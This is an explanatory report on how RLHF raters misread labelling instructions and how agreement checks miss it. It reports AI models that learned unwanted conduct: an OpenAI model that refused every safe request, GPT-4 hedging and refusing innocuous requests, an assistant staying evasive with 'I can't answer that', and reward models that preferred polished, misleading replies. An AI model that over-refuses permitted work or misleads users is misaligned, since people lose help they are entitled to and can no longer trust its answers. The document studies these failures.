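# Detecting when human raters interpret feedback instructions differently than designers intend

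## How preference data is collected and where readings can differ

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgements. They pay raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then moves the model towards the sort of response that raters preferred. Raters work from written instructions that set out one or more criteria, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The designers, who write the instructions and decide what the labels should capture, have a specific meaning in mind for each criterion, which is called the intended reading. A rater can carefully and consistently apply a different meaning, and the model then learns from labels that measure something the designers didn't ask for.

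Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because people who answer questionnaires also interpret words in ways the question writers did not foresee. Most known methods for detecting it come from survey research, and few have been properly tested on preference data.

### From instructions to a trained model

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) splits its simplest form into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. Second, where several raters judged the same outputs, the designers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the designers fit a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some related methods, such as Direct Preference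 Optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the raters' labels just as much.

Before the first of these steps, a lab arranges to buy the data from a vendor, a process Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. The lab and vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents that cover many corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and teams expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Outsiders rarely see the instructions. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them.

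*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes the common practice, in which raters receive PDF instructions with no feedback or questions and start production immediately. Quality is checked after the data is in, so the lab doesn't find out what a rater took "helpful" to mean until it has paid for the labels.

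Each item of preference data is a pair of responses to one prompt, with a mark for the better one. Raters often give a graded answer. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other interfaces have five points with a tie in the middle. Training usually discards the grades and keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

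The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it sets

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer one response. A reward model that fits this pair exactly scores that response higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The raters' reasons appear nowhere in the equation. Seventy people who chose a response because it was right and seventy who chose it because it was friendly produce the same 0.85.

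### What human labels still do in 2026

Human raters no longer supply all of this signal, and probably don't supply most of it. In many pipelines, another AI model now makes the comparison. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, estimates that this costs less than a cent per prompt, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human label, and says that AI feedback eventually became the default. Mathematics and coding tasks often need no preference data because a program can check the answer against a known solution, an approach called *verifiable rewards*. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision when automatic checks are unavailable.

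Designers still use preference data because it applies to almost anything, including qualities no program can check, such as whether an answer was kind or suited a beginner. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, whereas preference-based reward models work broadly but need preference labels and can be opaque.

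The labs' own documents confirm that people are still involved, but not how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's July *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning alongside synthetic data and user feedback, but does not say what share of the preferences came from humans. Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown and that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive moat.

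In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though they call it an open possibility that misread instructions are a shrinking problem. Misreadings can also affect the choice of AI judges. Designers often check these judges against human labels, and if the people who produced the labels misread the criterion, the check favours judges that share the misreading. With fewer human labels, each one may therefore matter more than it used to.

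### Labelling as a survey question

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue for borrowing from survey research. A labelling screen looks much like a web survey, with some material, a question and a few closed answer choices. They also describe how the two differ. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, while a labeller sees the same question repeatedly and often continues until they decide to stop. Survey questions mostly concern the respondent's own life, while labelling questions mostly concern an object outside it, although preference questions sit somewhere between. Pollsters want to know what share of a population holds a view, while model builders want patterns that predict labels for text nobody has labelled. In both cases, the answer is useful only if the person understood the question as its author did.

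For example, designers might ask raters to "choose the more helpful response", using "helpful" to mean "correctly solves the user's stated problem". A user asks why their homemade bread is so dense. Response A is two sentences long: the dough probably hasn't risen for long enough, and the user should let it double in size before baking. Response B is long and warm, with reassurance that everyone bakes a few dense loaves at first, followed by ten tips. Nine are sound, but the tenth, to knead in more flour whenever the dough feels sticky, makes a loaf denser.

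| What the rater takes "helpful" to mean | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly solves the stated problem (intended) | A | It gives the likely cause and a fix that works; B includes advice that makes the problem worse |
| Informative | B | Nine sound tips offer more than one, even with a bad tip among them |
| Supportive | B | It encourages a discouraged beginner; A is curt |

This is a separating pair, meaning that raters with two different readings of the instructions would choose different responses. It separates the intended reading from the other two, but not "informative" from "supportive", since raters with either of those readings would choose B. To separate those two, the designers would need a pair such as a dry list of twenty tips and a short, kind note. Many pairs don't separate any readings. For example, if one response is correct, thorough and friendly and the other is wrong,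 incomplete and rude, every rater picks the first, whatever they think "helpful" means.

The number of raters who hold a reading also matters. If nearly all of them take "helpful" to mean informative, the reading is shared, and almost everyone chooses B. If only some do, the reading is split, and the votes divide. When 70 of 100 raters hold either of the unintended readings, the reward model from the earlier calculation scores B higher by 0.85, and training pushes the assistant towards long, warm answers with occasional mistakes.

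Eckman and colleagues use a standard model from survey psychology to explain where answers go wrong. It has four steps, and a rater who judges the bread pair goes through all of them:

1. Comprehension. The rater reads the question, both responses and the instruction, and settles on what "more helpful" asks for. They may miss a word, or take it in a sense the designers did not have in mind.
2. Retrieval. The rater calls up what they know about baking and what they remember of the guidelines. A rater who does not know what extra flour does to a loaf will let the tenth tip pass.
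3. Integration. The rater weighs A's single good fix against B's spread of advice and its kindness. This takes effort, and a tired rater may not make it.
4. Mapping. The rater turns the verdict into a point on the scale. If they think the two responses equally good and the scale has no tie, they must still pick one.

People do not always take the steps in order. The answer choices can lead a respondent to go back and reinterpret the question. Similarly, a rater with no firm idea of what "helpful" means could easily decide, after seeing B's ten tips next to A's one, that helpfulness is about coverage.

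Some survey findings suggest that problems at the comprehension step are likely. Respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept, and people believe they understand words like "helpful." However, this is an inference from surveys. Eckman and colleagues suspected that the survey rules for clear wording would also improve labels, but in 2024 they knew of no research that had tested this.

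Firmer evidence shows that the design of a labeling task changes the labels. In a 2023 experiment, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned labelers to different versions of a screen for marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Across five versions, the share of labels for offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% and for hate speech from 27% to 34%, according to a 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues. A choice designers might think cosmetic can therefore move labels by several percentage points, though the experiment did not use preference pairs and does not show that anyone's understanding of "offensive" changed.

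### The forms a different reading takes

A rater has a different reading when they consistently apply a meaning the designers did not intend. In the simplest case, the rater takes a word in another sense. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example close to the one in the table, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They consider these separate qualities that share a label, so raters who disagree in this way are judging different things.

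A rater can also understand a label correctly but apply it to the wrong thing. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied safety ratings of conversations where raters were supposed to judge only the model's response. Some raters systematically marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the model had replied safely. These raters may have understood "unsafe" correctly, but they were judging the whole exchange.

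Differences in weighting are harder to spot, because a rater who weighs a criterion differently can still define it correctly. A rater may agree that a helpful answer must solve the problem correctly, but treat one bad tip in ten as a small deduction when the designers would treat it as decisive. Raters can also weigh criteria differently against each other. When a fuller answer is also riskier, the result depends on how much harmlessness counts against helpfulness, and each rater has to decide that if it isn't specified in the instructions.

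Raters may also substitute an easier judgment for the one they were asked to make, such as comparing the length of two answers instead of checking ten baking tips. Survey researchers use the term *satisficing* for shortcuts like this, where a respondent settles for a good-enough answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two that matter for preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Taking a shortcut now and then, late in a shift, is inattention. But a rater who picks the longer answer on every pair produces the same labels as one who believes "helpful" means "long", so it makes sense to count this as a different reading of the instructions, even if the rater wouldn't describe it that way.

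### What is not a different reading

Raters often disagree, and only part of that disagreement comes from reading the instructions differently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. The raters disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. This figure alone doesn't show why they disagreed.

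Some disagreement between raters comes from slips. A rater who holds the intended reading but skims past the flour tip may choose B, and that label looks the same as one from a rater who wanted warmth. Such slips do limited damage if they are rare and independent. If every rater shares the intended reading and one in ten slips on the bread pair, A still wins nine to one, and the reward model scores it higher by about 2.2. Adding raters makes that result more secure, but if the added raters share a different reading, they strengthen the wrong answer instead.

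Other labels come from people with no settled opinion. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions even when they have no view, and that their answers change when they are asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI conversations. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. Four looked like task confusion or careless reading, and only one seemed to be a genuine view that had not yet settled. These proportions don't measure how often raters read instructions differently, because a rater who always reads "helpful"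 as "supportive" gives identical content the same score and never enters such a sample.

Misreading is hardest to distinguish from value disagreement, in which raters understand the criterion as the designers do but differ on what is good or harmful. Two raters may both know that "harmless" rules out content that demeans people, yet disagree about whether a joke about monks is demeaning. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical framework for tasks of this kind, where several interpretations are valid and disagreement is not simply error. Oesterling and colleagues warn that the distinction is often unclear, because clarifying a vague instruction can require taking a side. Their example is the principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make precise without deciding whose idea of equality counts. To call a rater's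 interpretation a "misreading" is also to assume that raters should extend the designers' judgement to new cases, which is only one of three roles that Coyne distinguishes for them.

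## Recorded cases and their effect on the trained model

Few published accounts trace how a gap between raters and designers affected the trained model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest and one of the earliest. It describes how OpenAI used human choices to teach GPT-2, an early language model, to write summaries, and ended up with a model that mostly copied from the source text.

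### The summarisers that learned to copy

The project used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters hired through Scale AI, a labelling company, read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The main model for each kind of text learned from about 60,000 of these choices. Raters kept receiving new summaries while the model trained and typically returned their labels within about half an hour, which left little time to check them.

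The short written instructions didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as "useful and a good summary in general", accurate on the important points and understandable on its own. A bad summary contained information that wasn't in the text or, for news, quotations that weren't word for word in the article. Scale also received about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves.

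After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the same project, reports that before any training on human choices, only about 4% and 8% of the sentences, respectively, came straight from the source. The copying was somewhat selective, since the model often opened with the first words of a Reddit post but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

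By majority vote of three, raters preferred the model's summary to a human-written one on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. When a program simply copied the first three sentences of the text, raters preferred that to the human summary even more often, 97% and 89% of the time, and narrowly preferred it to the trained model's summary as well. The researchers disagreed with the raters. They found the human summaries accurate and thought those summaries captured the overall message better.

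One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The untrained model sometimes copied, its copies were accurate, and raters rewarded them.

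Accuracy can explain why the copier beat other models, but not why it beat human summaries that the researchers considered accurate. The other explanation is that raters could work faster by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", as OpenAI puts it, because checking whether a summary copies the text takes much less time than judging whether it covers the main points.

### A different reading or a missing instruction?

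Two researchers later labelled a sample of items that several raters had already answered. The table gives the share of items on which two people picked the same one of four options. The comparison task, in the last column, was to pick the most positive and happy continuation of a story.

| Pair of people | Reddit summaries | Happy continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |
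| A researcher and a rater | 38% ± 5 | 44% ± 5 |
| Two raters | 46% ± 2 | 38% ± 2 |
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |

On the story task, raters agreed with a researcher somewhat more often than with each other, as they would if they were judging the same thing as the researchers but with more noise. On summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with a researcher, which is what a reading shared among raters would produce. This is weak evidence because the gap on summaries is eight points, with error margins of five and two. The paper's main text also gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters on stories and summaries, while the table gives those figures for pairs of raters, so one of the two is mistaken. And the sample came from the untrained model, which seldom copied, so it can't directly measure a preference for copying.

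Scale's quality control could have made raters more uniform in how they interpreted the instructions. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, then screened freelancers using items on which that group agreed. If the trusted raters already favoured copying, this would have screened out freelancers who interpreted the instructions as intended. Scale sometimes compared labels with a few gold labels from the researchers, but the researchers still missed the preference for copying during data collection.

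The copying seems to result mostly from an omission in the instructions rather than a different reading of them. Raters who picked an accurate copy over a garbled paraphrase did what the instructions asked, because the designers wanted summaries in fresh words but had not said so. The preference for opening sentences over human summaries is harder to explain this way, because the instructions did ask for the important points. News articles usually put those first, so three copied sentences may make a decent summary. Reddit posts have no such convention, yet the preference was stronger there.

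The Reddit result therefore probably does involve a different reading, a widely shared shortcut that raters applied consistently. If raters voted independently and with the same odds on every post, a 97% win rate among majorities of three corresponds to about 90% of individual votes. But some raters may have taken "information that doesn't appear in the text" to include wording that doesn't appear in the text, and so marked down any paraphrase, a possibility Ziegler and colleagues don't discuss. This literal reading can't be distinguished from haste by votes alone, and both explanations in the paper are inferred from votes. Asking a few raters why they had rejected the human summaries might have settled the question.

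### Later cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's next summarisation project, which monitored raters by comparing their choices with the researchers', had a milder problem of the same kind. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. People reasonably differ on how to weigh coverage against brevity, so the raters may have weighed them differently from the researchers on a point the instructions left open.

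Anthropic's instructions to raters had a clearer omission when it trained an assistant to be harmless. Raters rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and once the assistant had met an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trace this to the instructions, which simply asked for the more harmless response. The raters understood the word correctly, since a refusal to engage is harmless, but the designers had also wanted the assistant to explain its objections and hadn't told the raters. In later tests, they asked raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues also mention another possible cause. Raters in the original collection had picked the more *harmful* reply at each step so that they could keep trying to provoke the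 model.

The same data contains a case where the designers did state what they wanted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic largely let raters define helpfulness but told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers. Raters still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. They may have given honesty little weight or never clicked the links, and the researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking. The reward model had a similar weakness. In each of its three most confident mistakes on a separate set of test comparisons, it scored a polished but misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance.

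*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in a single sentence. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. These raters may have agreed with the designers about what a helpful reply does but pictured an American user. The paper doesn't say how many raters did this or whether a model learned the same preference, so the case is evidence only that such readings occur.

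In another case, Mu and colleagues asked raters who had been labelling similar prompts for months to gather diverse responses to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. The instructions didn't specify how often the set for a safe request should include a needless refusal, to be scored low. Only about a third of the sets did, so the data held three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The resulting model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers discovered the problem only after the training run. They added refusals to the data by hand and trained again, and they also explained to raters, with examples, what "diverse" meant. Even the repaired model refused about 15% of safe requests in their human evaluation, compared with 2% for a model trained without the safety data.

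OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* reports that after training on human feedback, the model sometimes behaved badly on prompts for which the instructions to raters were underspecified. An early version also refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. OpenAI responded by adding another reward from an AI classifier that followed a written rubric. The card doesn't reproduce the instructions to raters, so outsiders can't tell how raters interpreted them.

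Coyne thinks that many, if not most, instructions in the research literature have such gaps, and gives as an example InstructGPT's instructions, which told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that to mean applying company policy, their own standards or their community's, and might not be able to say what was unclear.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

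The more recent cases are smaller, and none shows how a misread instruction affected a trained model. The case closest to preference data is *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle both images and text. In a pilot, some raters flagged details that the image didn't make clear, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The designers wanted raters to flag only objective errors, so they rewrote the instructions to stress this before the main collection.

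A category's name alone can mislead annotators. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), annotators sorted model answers into five categories. The researchers intended one of these, "no regression", for cases where the model's original answer was already correct. Annotators sometimes took it to mean that performance hadn't got worse, and the researchers renamed it "already correct".

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compared how 247 raters and an AI scorer identified persuasion techniques in conversations between AI agents. Both had written definitions and examples, but the examples were somewhat broader than the definitions. By reading 48 of the disagreements, the researchers found that raters tended to follow the definitions, while the scorer tended to follow the examples. Designers whose instructions contradict themselves like this haven't settled on an intended reading.

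Oesterling and colleagues, who found raters judging whole conversations instead of only the model's reply, found two other patterns in the same safety ratings. Some raters marked a reply unsafe if the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The gold labels count both kinds of reply as safe. The researchers concede that the objection to changing the subject was reasonable, since the policy didn't say whether doing so was acceptable.

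### What the reward model learns from mixed readings

The *GPT-4 System Card* describes a reward model as predicting "the average labeler's preference". When raters interpret the instructions differently, that average may match no rater's view. The bread example assumed that raters always vote according to their interpretation. Real raters are less consistent, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this.

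Suppose a share q of raters uses a different reading. Let d₁ be the amount by which response A outscores response B under the intended reading, and d₂ the same gap under the other reading. With σ as the logistic function from before, the share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = (1 − q)σ(d₁) + qσ(d₂).

A reward model that fits this pair exactly learns the gap ln(P/(1 − P)). If d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = −1.5, raters with the intended reading choose A about 82% of the time, and the others about 18%.

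| Share with the other reading (q) | Votes for A | Learned gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 44% | −0.26 |
| 1 | 18% | −1.50 |

At q = 0.5 the reward model gives the same score to two responses that every rater tells apart quite well, and at q = 0.6 it scores the wrong one higher.

In the row for q = 0.3, A still wins, but the quality the designers care about counts for only about a third of what it should. This can change the ranking when the responses also differ in other ways. Suppose B has a clear layout that adds 1 point to its score under both readings. The intended reading still favours A, by 0.5, while the other reading favours B by 2.5. With q = 0.3, the formula gives A 46% of the votes and a learned gap of −0.17, so the minority reading has reversed the order.

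The logistic form is a simplification, but it fits real data fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared its reward models' score gaps with raters' choices. The model trained only on helpfulness data matched the logistic curve closely, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. These results support using the logistic form, but they don't show how raters interpreted the instructions.

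### Why further training enlarges the error

A gap of −0.26 corresponds to a 56–44 vote for the wrong response, which sounds like a modest mistake. Reinforcement learning can turn it into a near-certainty. Designers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, with a strength β. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

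π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and r is the learned reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). If the original model was equally likely to give either response and β = 1, the trained model gives B 56% of the time, the same as B's share of the vote. At β = 0.1, it gives B about 93% of the time. At β = 0.03, B is roughly 5,000 times as likely as A.

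Ziegler and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The percentages are only an illustration, because their rewards were on a different scale and real training stops short of this optimum. In general, though, the weaker the penalty and the longer the training, the more a small learned preference dominates the model's behavior. Mu and colleagues saw this in their over-refusing model. Its reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers, and the trained model refused every time.

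Training also pushes the model towards responses unlike any that raters compared. If the reward model has learned to score warm replies highly, a reply warmer than anything in the data may score even higher. Bai and colleagues probably observed something similar with evasiveness. Raters using new instructions, which penalised evasion, gave their assistant lower harmlessness ratings late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming increasingly evasive because its reward model was trained on labels collected under the old instructions.

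New labels from the same raters don't correct the drift. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training, and the share of copied sentences on Reddit posts still rose from 4% to 71%. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, since a high win rate shows only that the model has learned what those raters reward.

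## Why agreement rates and consistency checks miss a different reading

Labs and vendors usually check preference labels before training on them. They measure how often raters agree, include items with an obvious answer to catch people who aren't reading, and occasionally show a rater the same pair twice. These checks are good at finding carelessness, but a careful rater who reads the instructions differently can pass all of them, because the checks compare a rater's answers with other raters' answers, the rater's own earlier answers, or answers nobody would dispute.

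In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found that teams rely mostly on agreement between raters. Several interviewees knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for outsiders to accept the data.

### What agreement statistics measure

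Two people who flip coins to choose between two responses agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person picks each answer. If raters pick the left and right responses equally often, P_e is 50%, and an agreement rate of 70% gives a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means two people systematically disagree. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides how much raters actually disagree by how much they would disagree if they labelled at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Alpha can handle missing labels. It can also handle graded scales, so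 a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" can count for less than a disagreement over which response is better.

Agreement on preferences is often modest. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters picked the same winner 72.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.25 on a preference task. Its raters matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement Anthropic reported with its own raters in 2022. These figures are weak evidence of how anyone read the instructions. Even if researchers and raters all read them as intended, they would agree on only about 63% of pairs if each followed that reading 75% of the time.

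The choice of statistic can also change how strong agreement appears. When raters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* judged whether an answer was complete, they said yes 11.8% of the time. Kappa for these judgements was 0.41, which implies raw agreement of about 88%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.85 on the same data.

In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) separates reliability, whether people apply a scheme consistently, from validity, whether they measure what the designers wanted. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. James also notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement. This may have happened with OpenAI's summary raters, if they were rewarding copied sentences to save time.

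### Shared and split readings in numbers

The earlier bread example shows how much an agreement rate can miss. Suppose the intended reading and one other reading favor different responses in every pair. Each rater has an 82% chance of picking the response that their own reading favors, independently of the other raters.

Two raters with the same reading agree when both follow it (0.82 × 0.82, or 67%) or both depart from it (0.18 × 0.18, or 3%). They therefore agree about 70% of the time, whichever reading they share. Two raters with opposite readings agree only when exactly one departs from their own reading, which happens about 30% of the time. In a large pool split evenly between the readings, two randomly chosen raters are as likely to share a reading as not, so they agree about 50% of the time.

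Now suppose a designer labels the same pairs and follows the intended reading 82% of the time too.

| Share of raters with the other reading (q) | Two raters agree | A rater and a designer agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 42% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |

The agreement rate among raters falls when the reading is split and recovers completely when everyone shares the wrong one. Kappa does the same, going from 0.4 to 0 and back to 0.4. If p is the chance that people follow their own reading, the two columns are

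- raters with each other: ½ + ½(2p − 1)²(1 − 2q)²
- raters with a designer: ½ + ½(2p − 1)²(1 − 2q)

The only difference is the square on the last bracket, which removes the minus sign that appears once more than half the raters hold the other reading. Agreement among raters is therefore the same whether 30% or 70% of them have misread the instructions. Collecting more labels from the same pool makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't help distinguish these two cases.

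Even a split between readings is harder to spot in practice, because both readings favor the same response in most pairs. If they favor different responses in only one pair in ten, and raters agree on 70% of the rest, the overall agreement rate drops from 70% to 68% when raters divide equally between the readings. If all raters share the reading the designers didn't intend, agreement with the designers drops to 66%. Few teams would investigate either change, so it matters which pairs the designers choose to label themselves.

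A low agreement rate can also have other causes. If all raters hold the intended reading but follow it only 63% of the time, they agree on 53% of separating pairs, the same rate as in the table when 30% of raters hold the other reading.

### Repeated pairs and attention checks

Showing raters the same pair again can help distinguish different readings from guessing. In the worked case, a rater who has forgotten the first answer repeats it about 70% of the time, even in an evenly split pool where raters agree with each other only 50% of the time. If everyone is guessing, both figures are 50%.

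In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) use a two-by-two grid to compare raters' consistency with themselves and their agreement with each other. Self-consistent raters who disagree with each other suggest differing perspectives. Low consistency and low agreement together suggest ambiguous items or poor work. High consistency and high agreement suggest a straightforward task with good labels, but the same pattern would appear if raters all misread the instructions in the same way. If raters interpreted the instructions differently from each other, the result would be classed as differing perspectives, as would a disagreement about values.

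To test the grid, the researchers had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, none of them preference tasks, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time. These items had caused disagreement before, so the rates are probably lower than usual. Two researchers then judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements didn't predict the agreement patterns. The two also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The grid is a plausible guide, but this experiment did not validate it.

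For preference pairs, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a similar figure. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices marked only "slightly better" were less stable, and the researchers left them out of later tests.

Few teams check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 relevant publications among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics, and most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items within the same session, when people may remember their answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues for wider use of the check, showing with a mathematical model that comparing raters with themselves can reveal more about their quality than comparing them with expert labels,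 especially when preferences are close to evenly divided. But in that model a fully committed rater gives nearly the same answer twice, and so would someone who always reads "helpful" as "supportive". A lab that replaced expert labels with repeated pairs would lose the only comparison in the table that reveals a shared misreading.

Attention checks are even less informative about how raters read the instructions, because they have to be easy. Scrambled text is not correct, informative or supportive, so raters with any of the three readings of "helpful" would reject it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the checks were answers taken from a different prompt, with their words in reverse order, or missing up to a third of their characters. Raters passed more than 97% of them on average. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of training tasks were attention tests, and each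 group of 500 raters had to pass at least 85% of them before the main collection could begin.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used all three kinds of check on ratings of how similar two AI responses were. When raters saw a pair again in reverse order, their score never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Raters may have had different ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers, or they may have shared one idea and used the scale differently.

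### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to measure inconsistency. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who held 8,011 conversations with AI models and scored 68,371 responses. In the other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

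Both figures are rough. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, so some of the score changes in the other pairs may have been reasonable. In an appendix, a much larger pool of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold gives a rate of about 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of raters' score differences exceeded 15 points. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

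Filtering out inconsistent raters probably flipped the majority harm label for about 11% of prompts, rather than the paper's headline figure of 18.6%. The test drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. According to the appendix, the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the draw included only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when it included only the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or just under 19%.

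The filter may also favour one reading of "harmful". It measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of prompts. A rater who takes "harmful" to mean "about a dangerous topic" will score everything in a theme alike and look very consistent. A rater who judges each request separately will score a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high, and so look less consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, which fits this explanation, though they may have been stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

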